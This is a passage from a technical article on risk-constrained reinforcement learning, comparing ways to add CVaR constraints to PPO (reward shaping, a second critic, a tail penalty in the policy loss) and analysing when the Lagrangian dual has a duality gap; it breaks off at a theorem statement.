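$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta\left(\sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty}\gamma^\tau r_\tau\right) \ \ge\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta\big(r(s,a)\big),$$

where the right-hand side is the per-step measure. A short argument shows why. Take the best per-step threshold $t$ and use $t/(1-\gamma)$ as the threshold for the return. The shortfall of the return is then at most the discounted sum of the shortfalls at the individual steps, because a surplus at one step can only reduce the total shortfall. Averaging and multiplying by $1/\beta$ gives the inequality. So raising the per-step CVaR raises a floor under the episode CVaR. Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*,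 had proved the counterpart for variance: the variance of the return is at most the per-step variance divided by $(1-\gamma)^2$.

The floor can be far below the true value. In the ten-step example, where 10 replaces $1/(1-\gamma)$, the floor on the average return of the worst tenth of episodes is $-10$. This is exact for the clustered process and ten times too pessimistic for the spread one. The bound does not account for how good and bad steps offset each other within an episode, or for the correlation between rewards at different times. A policy that raises the floor may therefore leave the episode CVaR unchanged or even lower it.

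Per-step CVaR can be uninformative when rewards are sparse. In a ten-step task that gives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal at the last step and 0 otherwise, at least nine-tenths of the steps have zero reward under any policy. The worst tenth of steps is therefore all zeros, and the per-step CVaR at $\beta = 0.1$ is 0 whether the policy always succeeds or always fails, so PPO can't improve the objective by changing the policy. Per-step CVaR needs rewards that reflect problems at the step where they occur, such as rewards based on a robot's speed or a portfolio's daily loss.

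For rewards of that kind, per-step risk can be a better measure than the risk of the final return. Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues construct a deterministic example with two policies whose returns both have zero variance. The rewards of one policy swing more along the way, so its per-step variance is 100 times as large. A trader who must report results daily would want to distinguish between these policies, which no measure of the final return can do.

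## Adding a risk constraint around PPO

The per-step transformation also works for constraints. Lee and colleagues apply it to a quantity that must stay within a limit, multiply the result by a multiplier, and add it to the reward. In their experiments, the objective is the ordinary expected return. The limit applies to a second quantity $v(s,a)$ for which high values are bad, such as a robot's speed:

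$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty}\gamma^\tau r(s_\tau,a_\tau)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{CVaR}^{\beta}_{\nu^\pi}(v) \le c.$$

Because $v$ is a cost, this CVaR is the average of the highest fraction $\beta$ of $v$ values under the occupancy measure. One task is Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with $\beta = 0.3$ and $c = 0.7402$, half the top speed that ordinary PPO reaches. The constraint limits the average speed over the fastest 30% of time steps to about 0.74.

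### The modified reward

Lee and colleagues treat $-v$ as a reward and apply the OCE formula to it. The constraint holds exactly when some number $t$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu^\pi}\left[c + t - \tfrac{1}{\beta}(t+v)_+\right] \ge 0.$$

With a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, the reward that PPO receives at each step is

$$r + \lambda\left(c + t - \tfrac{1}{\beta}(t+v)_+\right).$$

$t$ is a threshold for $-v$, so it is negative when speeds are positive, and $-t$ is a threshold speed. The term $(t+v)_+$ is the amount by which the speed exceeds $-t$. It has a minus sign because excess speed is bad, and the factor $1/\beta$ corrects for averaging over all steps when only a fraction $\beta$ of them belong to the tail. The limit $c$ has a plus sign because a higher limit leaves more room. The sum $c + t$ is the distance from the threshold speed up to the limit, so raising the threshold speed reduces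 it. Without $t$ in this sum, a very high threshold speed would remove the penalty with no offsetting decrease.

With $c = 0.74$, $\beta = 0.3$, $t = -0.7$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, a speed of 1.0 gives an excess of 0.3, or 1 after dividing by $\beta$. The reward then changes by $0.5 \times (0.04 - 1) = -0.48$. A speed of 0.5 gives no excess, so the reward changes by $0.5 \times 0.04 = +0.02$. The change is zero at a speed of 0.712, slightly below the limit.

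A badly chosen $t$ can make the constraint look more violated than it is, but never less. Suppose half of all steps have speed 1.0 and half have speed 0.5. The fastest 30% of steps average 1.0, which is 0.26 over the limit. At $t = -1$ the expectation above is exactly $-0.26$, but at $t = -0.7$ it is $0.04 - 0.15/0.3 = -0.46$. A policy that meets the constraint at even one value of $t$ therefore meets the true constraint. Lee and colleagues use this fact to move $t$ out of the constraint and search over $t$ and the policy together.

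The same construction covers several constraints and a risk-averse objective. Each has its own threshold and can have its own $\beta$. For another OCE, the function $g$ replaces $-\frac{1}{\beta}(-\,\cdot\,)_+$. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives an ordinary constraint on the mean, because the term in brackets becomes $c - v$ when the threshold speed is no higher than any speed that occurs.

The constant $\lambda(c+t)$ does not change which policy is best if all episodes have the same length. But a Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so the constant rewards staying upright when $c + t$ is positive and penalises it when $c + t$ is negative. If $\lambda$ is so large that the modified reward is negative on average, PPO can raise the return by letting the robot fall early.

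### One round of the algorithm

The wrapper starts with a value of $t$ and a value of $\lambda$. For Hopper these are −0.1 and 0. Each round then has four steps:

1. Hold $t$ and $\lambda$ fixed and build the modified reward from them.
2. Run PPO on this reward. Lee and colleagues use rollouts of 2,048 steps, and PPO makes ten passes over each rollout in 32 minibatches, or 320 gradient steps. The clipping range is 0.2 and $\gamma$ is 0.99.
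3. Freeze the policy and collect $n$ fresh trajectories with it. Estimate the gradients for $\lambda$ and $t$ from these.
4. Take one gradient step that lowers the Lagrangian in $\lambda$ and one that raises it in $t$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \Pi_\Lambda\left(\lambda - \eta_\lambda \widehat{\nabla}_\lambda \mathcal{L}\right), \qquad t \leftarrow \Pi_{\mathcal{T}}\left(t + \eta_t \widehat{\nabla}_t \mathcal{L}\right).$$

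The projections $\Pi$ replace any value outside the allowed range with the nearest value inside it. For $\lambda$, the range runs from 0 to some upper bound, and for $t$, it covers the possible values of $-v$. After the last round, the algorithm returns a policy drawn at random from all the rounds, because the convergence theorem covers that kind of output.

Step 3 uses fresh trajectories because PPO's own batch was collected before its 320 gradient steps, so the speeds in it may no longer be typical of the current policy. The next PPO cycle starts from this same policy, so it could also train on the fresh trajectories if the program stores $r$ and $v$ separately and recomputes the modified reward with the new $t$ and $\lambda$.

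Lee and colleagues tried 2, 4, 8 and 16 trajectories per update and chose 8 as the best compromise between running time and smooth gradients. They wanted $t$ and $\lambda$ to settle within 15 million time steps, so they tested step sizes from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-7}$ on Hopper and on Walker2d, a two-legged robot, and chose $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for both variables. The wrapper doesn't change PPO's code, but it adds settings that need tuning.

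### How λ and t move

For fixed $\pi$, the Lagrangian is linear in $\lambda$, and its derivative is the constraint term itself:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \lambda} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(c + t - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\nu^\pi}[(t+v)_+]\right).$$

If the constraint looks violated, the gradient with respect to $\lambda$ is negative, so the descent step increases $\lambda$. If the constraint looks satisfied with slack, $\lambda$ decreases until it reaches 0.

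The derivative for $t$ comes from the same balance that makes the best CVaR threshold a quantile. With a risk-neutral objective, $t$ appears only inside the bracket that $\lambda$ multiplies, so

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial t} = \frac{\lambda}{1-\gamma}\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,P_{\nu^\pi}(v > -t)\right).$$

The derivative is zero when exactly a fraction $\beta$ of the steps have a speed above $-t$. If the fraction is larger, $t$ falls and the threshold speed $-t$ rises, so $-t$ tracks the speed that separates the fastest 30% of steps from the rest. If many steps have the same speed, there may be no threshold that gives a fraction of exactly $\beta$, and $t$ then oscillates around the best value.

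In the example with half of the steps at speed 1.0 and half at 0.5, the bracket for $\lambda$ is −0.46 and the derivative for $t$ is $0.5 \times (1 - 0.5/0.3) = -0.33$. Both are then multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. With a step size of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, $\lambda$ rises from 0.5 to 0.5023 and $t$ falls from −0.7 to about −0.7017. The averages use discounted weights, so the first 100 steps of a long episode account for 63% of both gradients.

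Because the second gradient contains the factor $\lambda$, $t$ does not change while $\lambda$ is zero. This matters when $t$ starts at a poor value, as in the Hopper runs, which start at $\lambda = 0$ with a threshold speed of only 0.1. For a robot that moves at a constant speed, the constraint then looks violated as soon as that speed exceeds $0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.64 = 0.292$, far below the true limit. $\lambda$ then starts to rise, $t$ begins to change, and the constraint gradually loosens to its intended strength. The first increase in $\lambda$ can therefore come from a poor threshold rather than a real violation.

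Dropping the factor $\lambda$ from the update would avoid the problem. So would setting $-t$ directly to the observed quantile, which is how Bonetti's unconstrained algorithm sets its own threshold. When $\lambda$ is positive, $t$ settles at the same point with either change, but the convergence theorem of Lee and colleagues covers only the original gradient step. A risk-averse objective has a separate threshold, which keeps moving because its gradient does not include $\lambda$.

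The threshold has almost no effect when $v$ can only be 0 or 1. Lee and colleagues use such costs in navigation tasks, where $v = 1$ marks a violation, with $c = 0$ and an initial $t$ of 0. As long as fewer than 30% of the steps are violations, the gradient keeps $t$ at 0, the end of its range. The modified reward is then $r - (\lambda/0.3)\,v$, an ordinary penalty on each violation. The CVaR of $v$ is the frequency of violations divided by 0.3, so limiting it is the same as limiting the average cost. The bracketed term in the gradient for $\lambda$ is also never positive when $c = 0$, so $\lambda$ can rise but never fall.

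### A second critic for the constraint

An older method keeps the reward and the cost separate until PPO computes the advantages. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a benchmark of 18 simulated control tasks, and used PPO with an adaptive penalty, now known as PPO-Lagrangian, as one of its baselines. PPO-Lagrangian limits the expected total cost, $J_C(\pi) \le d$, and does not give extra weight to the tail.

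Ray and colleagues argue for an adaptive penalty on the grounds that nobody can work out before training which fixed penalty corresponds to a required level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may fail to learn anything.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, write the policy gradient of such methods as

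$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta) - \lambda\,\nabla_\theta J_C(\pi_\theta).$$

The multiplier rises in proportion to $J_C - d$ when the cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. Until it reaches zero, the multiplier is a running total of past violations, so it tends to oscillate.

To apply this to PPO, one can train a second critic that predicts future cost. The clipped objective then replaces the usual advantage with $A^r - \lambda A^C$, where $A^r$ is the reward advantage and $A^C$ is the cost advantage, each computed from its own critic. If both critics are exact, this gives the same policy gradient as subtracting $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward, because expectation is linear. In practice the two methods differ because subtracting the cost from the reward requires a single critic to learn the return of reward and cost combined.

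A single critic trained on the modified reward has a target that shifts with $\lambda$ and $t$, as ROSA's does with $t$. In the worked example, a robot that always moves at speed 1.0 loses 0.48 per step to the constraint, for a discounted total of 48. Doubling $\lambda$ raises that total to 96, even though the robot behaves the same. With step sizes as small as those of Lee and colleagues, the target shifts only slightly in each round, so slow updates are one way to make a single critic workable. Their critic takes only the state as input, so it can't adjust to a new $\lambda$ without further training.

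With two critics, neither critic's target depends on $\lambda$, so a new multiplier takes effect immediately and fully. A CVaR constraint could also use a second critic, for $\frac{1}{\beta}(t+v)_+ - t - c$. Its target would still change with $t$ but not with $\lambda$. However, PPO could no longer be treated as a black box, because its critic loss and advantage calculation would both have to change.

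*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) also uses two value networks, and it clips the reward and cost terms separately. This differs from clipping the combined advantage only when the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one is outside the clipping range. Suppose an action has $A^r = 2$, $A^C = 1$ and $\lambda = 3$, so its combined advantage is −1. Both versions lower the action's probability until the ratio reaches the lower clipping limit, here 0.8. If other updates push the ratio below that, the combined version has no gradient. With separate clipping, the cost term has no gradient either, but the reward term does, and it raises the probability again.

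### A tail penalty in the policy loss

The constraint can also enter through an extra term in the loss that trains the policy. Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, do this in a method called CPPO. It maximises the expected return while keeping the CVaR of the return of whole episodes above a level $c$. If $D(\xi)$ is the discounted return of episode $\xi$ and $P_\theta(\xi)$ is the episode's probability under the policy, the gradient of the Lagrangian is

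$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\left[\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\xi)\left(D(\xi) - \tfrac{\lambda}{\beta}\,(t - D(\xi))_+\right)\right].$$

CPPO replaces the first part with PPO's usual clipped objective and keeps the second part unchanged. The critic learns only the original reward, so changes in $t$ and $\lambda$ never affect its target. But the penalty has no critic of its own, so every action in a bad episode receives the same penalty, even the good ones. This penalty can be very large. With $\beta = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 1$, a return that falls 10 short of the threshold puts a weight of 200 on every action in the episode.

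CPPO also doesn't add a budget to the state, although return-based risk generally requires one. Its policy therefore can't take more or less risk depending on how the episode has gone so far. In the two-step problem of the previous section, it could reach a CVaR of at most 0.5, while a policy that knows the running total reaches 0.75.

The purpose of the constraint is robustness. Ying and colleagues prove that when the environment's transition probabilities change, the expected return changes by at most

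$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\max_{s,a} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\;\left(\max_s V(s) - \min_s V(s)\right),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance between the old and new probabilities. They obtain a similar bound for noise in the observations. Raising the value of the worst states narrows the range in the last bracket, and the CVaR of the return serves as a softer stand-in for that worst value. The connection is loose. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the first factor is 198, so the bound says little unless the change in the environment is tiny. A policy that does badly everywhere also has a small range, and Ying and colleagues use this to explain why two weak baselines held up well under disturbances.

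They also bound how much the constraint can reduce the mean return. If no episode can return more than $M$ and the best unconstrained policy has mean return $J^\star$, the best constrained policy has a mean return of at least $(J^\star - (1-\beta)M)/\beta$. With $J^\star = 95$ and $M = 100$, this lower bound is 90 at $\beta = 0.5$ but only 50 at $\beta = 0.1$.

In practice, CPPO resets $c$ during training to the average return of the worst $K$ of the $N$ episodes in the previous batch, where $K/N$ is larger than $\beta$. This average is higher than the average over the worst $\beta$ fraction, so a policy that has stopped changing always violates the constraint if its returns vary. The constraint therefore keeps pushing training to raise the worst returns, rather than setting a limit that the final policy satisfies.

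Ying and colleagues trained ten policies per method on each of five simulated robots. CPPO had a higher mean return than PPO on all five, including 3,145 against 2,726 on Hopper and 183 against 122 on Swimmer. On Hopper, the standard deviation across the ten policies was 158 for CPPO and 886 for PPO. On Ant, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the differences in mean return were smaller than one standard deviation. CPPO also had higher returns on Swimmer and Hopper when the tests changed the robot's mass or added noise to its observations. The comparison uses average returns and does not measure whether the CVaR constraint held.

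Ray and colleagues make a more basic objection, that risk measures on the task's own return conflate task performance with safety. A robot that earns a high reward by running dangerously fast can satisfy any lower bound on its return. Lee and colleagues' wrapper avoids this problem because $v$ can be a separate quantity.

### Clipping the tail penalty

In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) adapted CPPO to four-legged robots and changed the penalty in two ways.

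The first is how the method computes returns. Thousands of simulated robots run in parallel, and waiting for every episode to end would be slow. Zeng and Dixit cut each trajectory after $T$ steps and use the critic's prediction for the rest:

$$\tilde D = \sum_{\tau=0}^{T-1}\gamma^\tau r_\tau + \gamma^T V(s_T).$$

This makes the tail look better than it is, because $V(s_T)$ averages over everything that might happen later. Suppose every robot has a 10% chance of falling after step $T$, with a loss of 10 if it falls. The critic predicts a loss of 1 for all of them, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the estimated tail loss is 1, while the true tail loss is 10. Ying and colleagues prove that in the extreme case, where the critic replaces the entire return, the CVaR of the initial states' values is never below the CVaR of the returns.

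The second change clips the penalty. With $w$ for the probability ratio and $p = (t - \tilde D)_+$ for the shortfall, the loss includes the term

$$\tfrac{\lambda}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(w\,p,\ (1+\varepsilon')\,p\right)\right],$$

where $\varepsilon'$ is a second clipping threshold. Training minimises this loss, so the term should lower the probability of actions that led to a shortfall. But the minimum is flat when $w$ is above $1+\varepsilon'$, where such an action has become more likely and the gradient is most needed. Below that point there is no limit on how far the penalty can push the probability down. PPO's own rule applied to a cost would give $\max(wp, (1-\varepsilon')p)$, and Belouadah and colleagues do use a maximum for their cost term. The formula thus doesn't provide the protection against large steps that was the reason for adding it.

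The three places to put the constraint compare as follows.

| | In the reward | In the advantage | In the policy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Lee and colleagues | PPO-Lagrangian | CPPO; Zeng and Dixit |
| Tail measured on | single time steps | none (expected cost) | returns |
| Code that changes | reward calculation | critic, advantage calculation | policy loss, storage of returns |
| Variables updated outside PPO's policy step | $t$, $\lambda$ | $\lambda$ | $t$, $\lambda$, and the limit $c$ |
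| Second critic | no | yes | no |
| Effect of new $t$ or $\lambda$ on the critic | target shifts with both | none from $\lambda$ | none, but no critic covers the penalty |

### The four-legged robot study

Zeng and Dixit trained their policies in a simulator to follow speed commands on flat ground, with random variation in the joints and noise in the observations. Training used 2,048 robots in parallel for 30,000 steps and took about 15 minutes on one graphics card. As in CPPO, the limit changes during training. Each update sets it to 0.7 times its old value plus 0.3 times the current $\beta$-quantile of the returns. The quantile is never below the CVaR, so once returns level off, the constraint stays violated unless all returns in the tail are equal. The multiplier then keeps rising until it reaches a preset maximum, after which the method applies a penalty with that fixed weight.

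Over ten runs at $\beta = 0.25$, the new method learned more slowly than PPO at first but ended with similar returns in the training environment. CPPO was unstable and slower to converge. Zeng and Dixit take this as support for their two changes, but the comparison tests both together, so it cannot show which one helped.

They then tested policies trained at five levels of $\beta$, from 0.05 to 0.75, and a PPO policy in eight altered simulations. The best level of caution depended on the disturbance. The most cautious policies did best under drifting noise in the speed readings, delayed commands, rough terrain and random pushes. In two of the eight conditions, drifting noise and delayed commands, the policy for $\beta = 0.05$ had nearly twice PPO's mean return and CVaR. The policy for $\beta = 0.25$ was best with altered friction and with outdated observations. PPO was best with altered joint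 gains and on a slope.

The hardware tests used a Unitree Go2 robot, with 15 trials per policy in each setting. The robot walked on flat ground, over a ramp, and on turf that hid soft cones 11 cm high. The table gives the success rate and the reward per second.

| Setting | $\beta = 0.05$ | $\beta = 0.25$ | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 100%, 1.05 | 100%, 1.31 | 100%, 1.35 |
| Ramp | 55%, 0.95 | 70%, 1.32 | 30%, 1.18 |
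| Turf with hidden cones | 85%, 1.01 | 60%, 1.14 | 55%, 1.09 |

Both cautious policies succeeded more often than PPO on the ramp and on the turf. More caution was not always better, as the policy for $\beta = 0.05$ took short steps and sometimes could not climb the ramp at all. The samples are small, so 85% against 55% on the turf is about 13 successes against 8. The rates must also be approximate, since 70% of 15 trials is not a whole number.

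No single $\beta$ was best everywhere, so Zeng and Dixit added a bandit algorithm, which tries several options and increasingly picks the one with the best observed results. It chose among the three policies after every short episode, using only the reward. Within about two minutes it settled on PPO on flat ground and on $\beta = 0.25$ on the ramp. On the turf it ruled out $\beta = 0.05$, the policy that fell least often, because it walked slowly and earned less reward. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that selecting by average reward ignores the risk of failure, which the constraint was meant to control.

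## When the Lagrangian and the constrained problem have the same solution

The updates of $\lambda$ and $t$ steer the wrapper towards a solution of the Lagrangian problem, but the user wants a solution of the constrained problem. The two problems differ in the order of their operations:

$$P^\star = \max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda), \qquad D^\star = \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \max_\pi \mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda).$$

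$P^\star$ is the best value of the constrained problem. If a policy breaks a constraint, the minimum over $\lambda$ is $-\infty$, so only policies that satisfy every constraint can attain the outer maximum. $D^\star$ is the value of the Lagrangian dual, in which the solver optimises the policy for a given $\lambda$, as PPO does inside a wrapper. For every $\lambda$, the best policy for the constrained problem has a Lagrangian value of at least $P^\star$, so $D^\star$ is never below $P^\star$. The duality gap is $D^\star - P^\star$.

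The earlier choice between a risky and a safe policy has such a gap. The task was to maximise the mean while keeping $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ at −1 or above. Only the safe policy does this, so $P^\star = 0.4$. The Lagrangians of the risky and safe policies, $0.5 - 3\lambda$ and $0.4 + 1.4\lambda$, cross at $\lambda \approx 0.0227$, where both equal 0.432, so $D^\star = 0.432$ and the gap is 0.032. At that multiplier, either policy maximises the Lagrangian, although the risky one violates the constraint by 3 and the safe one satisfies it with a slack of 1.4.

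This problem arises whenever $D^\star > P^\star$. A policy that maximised the Lagrangian at the best multiplier and met the constraint exactly would have objective value $D^\star$. No policy that satisfies the constraint has a value above $P^\star$, so the solver can't return one that does both. A proof that the wrapper converges to a solution of the Lagrangian problem is then of little use to someone who needs the constraint to hold.

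### Why expected rewards leave no gap

Randomising between policies can close the gap. Suppose that −4 and 0.4 were the expected values of a second reward instead of CVaRs, and that the agent could toss a biased coin before each episode to choose its policy. If it chose the risky policy 31.8% of the time, the expected second reward would be −1, exactly at the limit, and the mean main reward would be 0.432. The constrained problem would then have the same value as the dual.

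*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that $P^\star = D^\star$ for expected rewards in general, provided that all rewards are bounded and Slater's condition holds. This is true even though the problem is not convex in the policy.

The proof uses $P(\xi)$, the best value when each required level $c_i$ rises by $\xi_i$. By a standard theorem of convex analysis, the gap is zero if Slater's condition holds and $P$ is concave, which means that its value at an average of two sets of limits is at least the average of its two values. If we average the occupancy measures of the best policies for two sets of limits, the result is the occupancy measure of some policy. Each expected reward is an average over the occupancy measure, so this policy's expected rewards are the averages of the two original policies' rewards. It therefore meets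 the averaged limits and achieves the averaged value, so $P$ is concave.

The policy corresponding to an averaged occupancy measure $\nu$ chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\nu(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\nu(s,a')$. If one policy spends 30% of its time in a state and always takes action $a$ there, while another spends 10% of its time there and never takes $a$, the even mixture takes $a$ with probability $0.15/0.20 = 0.75$, whereas averaging the action probabilities would give 0.5. Within any one episode, the new policy behaves differently from tossing a coin to choose one of the two policies, but the two methods take each action in each state equally often on average, and expected rewards depend only on these frequencies.

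*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) gives a shorter proof for finitely many states and actions. In that case, the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, and the constrained problem is a linear program over it. Linear programs have no duality gap, and some multiplier $\lambda^\star$ attains the minimum in the dual.

Zero gap also limits how large that multiplier can be. With one constraint and a policy $\bar\pi$ that satisfies it by a margin $\xi$, the dual value is at least $V_0(\bar\pi) + \lambda^\star \xi$. Since it also equals $P^\star$,

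$$\lambda^\star \le \frac{P^\star - V_0(\bar\pi)}{\xi}.$$

In the coin-toss example, this gives $(0.432 - 0.4)/1.4 = 0.0227$, which is the exact multiplier. Such a bound justifies restricting $\lambda$ to a finite range, as the wrapper does. The range may need to be large if the margin $\xi$ is small.

The theorem shows that two values are equal, but it doesn't guarantee that the solver finds the right policy. At $\lambda = 0.0227$, every mixture of the risky and the safe policy has the same Lagrangian value, so a solver may return any of them, but only the mixture with 31.8% solves the constrained problem. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) addresses this difficulty, which also affects the choice of an algorithm's final policy.

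The argument also requires stochastic policies. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) points out that the occupancy measures of deterministic policies do not form a convex set, and proves zero duality gap for its own setting with a different argument. So if a user trains a stochastic policy but deploys only its most likely action, the theorem of Paternain and colleagues doesn't cover the deployed policy.

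### What CVaR changes

CVaR is not an average over the occupancy measure, and mixing two acceptable policies can produce an unacceptable one. Take $\beta = 0.5$ and a cost limit of 1. Policy A always costs 1. Policy B costs 2 with probability 0.25 and otherwise nothing. The worst half of B's outcomes consists of equal shares of 2 and 0, so both policies have a CVaR of 1 and both meet the limit. An even mixture costs 2 with probability 0.125, 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Its worst half contains all of the 2s and fills up with 1s:

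$$\frac{0.125 \times 2 + 0.375 \times 1}{0.5} = 1.25.$$

The mixture violates the limit, so the set of acceptable policies is not convex. This happens because the threshold in the CVaR formula depends on the policy. The CVaR is the minimum of $u + \frac{1}{\beta}\mathbb{E}[(C-u)_+]$ over all $u$, where $C$ is the cost and $u$ is the threshold cost ($-t$ in the wrapper's notation).

| Threshold cost | Policy A | Policy B | Even mixture |
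|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.375 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| CVaR (lowest value) | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |

At each fixed threshold, the mixture's value is the average of A's and B's. But A meets the limit only at a threshold of 1 and B only at a threshold of 0, so there is no single threshold at which both meet it.

This is consistent with CVaR being a convex risk measure, which is one reason for its popularity in finance. That convexity applies to splitting money between two investments, which averages their outcomes in every scenario. Averaging A's and B's costs in this way would give a cost of 1.5 with probability 0.25 and 0.5 otherwise, for a CVaR of 1. Tossing a coin between two policies instead averages their probability distributions, and CVaR is concave under that kind of averaging.

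*Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) limits the probability of a violation, a measure of safety that doesn't have this problem. If a coin toss chooses between two policies, the probability of a violation is the average of the policies' probabilities. Strong duality (a zero duality gap, attained by some multiplier) then follows by much the same argument as for expected rewards.

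A non-convex set of acceptable policies doesn't always produce a gap. If A and B were the only policies to mix, whichever earned more would solve both the constrained problem and its dual. A gap appears when the best acceptable policy is a mixture that the Lagrangian undervalues. In the example of the risky and the safe policy, a mixture with probability $q$ of the risky one has a $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ of $0.4 - 4.7q$ for $q$ up to about 0.95, which is lower than the average of the two CVaRs, $0.4 - 4.4q$. The limit of −1 allows $q = 0.298$, for a mean of 0.4298, which is below the dual value of 0.4318.

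That gap is tiny, but in a 2026 revision of *Strong Duality in Risk-Constrained Nonconvex Functional Programming* (2022), Kalogerias and Pougkakiotis construct an example with a large one. The action is a number $x$ between 0 and 1, and, with the signs changed so that the aim is to maximise a reward,

$$\text{reward} = x - \kappa x(1-x), \qquad \text{cost} = x + \kappa x(1-x), \qquad \kappa \ge 2.$$

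Action 0 has reward 0 and cost 0, and action 1 has reward 1 and cost 1. Every other action with positive reward has reward less than 1 and cost at least 1, so the only useful choice is how often to take action 1. If the agent takes it with probability $q$, the mean reward is $q$ and the CVaR of the cost is $\min(q/\beta, 1)$. With a limit $c$ on this CVaR between 0 and 1, the best policy has $q = \beta c$ and mean reward $\beta c$.

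The dual value is $c$, so the gap is $(1-\beta)c$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = 0.5$, the best feasible policy has a return of 0.05, while the dual value is 0.5. The solver's policy always takes action 1 if $\lambda$ is below 1 and always takes action 0 if it is above. At $\lambda = 1$, the two actions tie with a Lagrangian of 0.5, but the correct mixture has a Lagrangian of only 0.05, so no multiplier leads the solver to the correct policy. Slater's condition still holds because action 0 has zero cost. The gap shrinks to zero as $\beta$ approaches 1 and CVaR becomes the mean.

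The counterexample also contradicts a theorem in *Strong Duality Relations in Nonconvex Risk-Constrained Learning* (Kalogerias and Pougkakiotis, 2023), which gives zero duality gap for CVaR constraints under conditions that this example satisfies.

### Keeping the threshold outside

One remedy is to fix the threshold $t$. Because every row of the table is linear, the CVaR constraint then becomes an ordinary constraint on an expected reward. Lee and colleagues use this to extend the theorem of Paternain and colleagues. If the rewards are bounded, the transformed rewards for a fixed $t$ are also bounded, so the duality gap for that $t$ is zero whenever some policy strictly satisfies the fixed-$t$ constraints.

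Lee and colleagues then maximise over $t$ last. Their Assumption 3.4 concerns the thresholds $t^\star$ that are best in the joint problem over policies and thresholds. It requires a convex and compact set $\mathcal{I}$ of thresholds that contains $t^\star$ and more than that one point, such that Slater's condition holds for the fixed-$t$ problem at every $t$ in $\mathcal{I}$. Then

$$\max_{t \in \mathcal{I}} \max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \mathcal{L}(\pi,t,\lambda) = \max_{t \in \mathcal{I}} \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \max_\pi \mathcal{L}(\pi,t,\lambda).$$

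Lee and colleagues call the result a partial Lagrangian relaxation because it swaps the minimum over $\lambda$ with the maximum over $\pi$ but not with the maximum over $t$. This relaxation closes the gap in the counterexample. At a threshold cost of 0, the constraint is $q/\beta \le c$, which is linear in $q$, and the dual value falls from $c$ to the correct $\beta c$. They note that earlier work on constraints for the whole return does not show a comparable link between the relaxation and the original problem.

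Lee and colleagues note that the set $\mathcal{I}$ is unknown in practice, and propose searching over the whole range of $t$ from a reasonable initial guess. They expect only an approximate solution without the assumption.

For a single limit $c$ on speed, however, a short calculation gives most of $\mathcal{I}$. Suppose some policy keeps the robot standing still. Its constraint value at a threshold speed $u \ge 0$ is $u$, so Slater's condition holds whenever $0 \le u < c$. The best threshold is a quantile of the optimal policy's speeds, so it can't exceed the average of the tail above it, which the constraint keeps at or below $c$. The assumption therefore holds unless the best threshold equals $c$, as it does for a robot that always moves exactly at the limit. Even then, thresholds slightly below the limit do nearly as well. With the Hopper settings, a threshold speed of 0.7 allows a constant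 speed of 0.712 instead of 0.74.

The navigation tasks set the limit at zero, so no policy has any slack at any threshold. Assumption 3.4 therefore fails for all of these tasks, and the duality result doesn't cover those experiments.

Keeping $t$ outside also moves the difficulty to the search over $t$. In the table, a threshold of 0.5 certifies neither A nor B. If A earns more than B, a search that starts at B's threshold of 0 has to cross a region where both policies appear to break the limit before it reaches A's threshold. The equality above holds for the best $t$ in $\mathcal{I}$, but the wrapper takes small gradient steps in $t$ and may stop at a worse one.

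### Neural networks and the remaining gap

A neural network can't represent every policy, and the occupancy measures of those it can represent need not form a convex set. Paternain and colleagues handle this with a condition on its accuracy. A family of policies $\pi_\theta$ is $\epsilon$-universal if, for every policy $\pi$, some $\theta$ satisfies

$$\max_s \int |\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_\theta(a \mid s)|\, da \le \epsilon.$$

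Small errors in the action probabilities can add up over an episode, but Paternain and colleagues prove that the total difference between the two occupancy measures is at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

Lee and colleagues build on this in their Theorem 3.5. Under Assumption 3.4, with an $\epsilon$-universal family that contains at least one acceptable policy,

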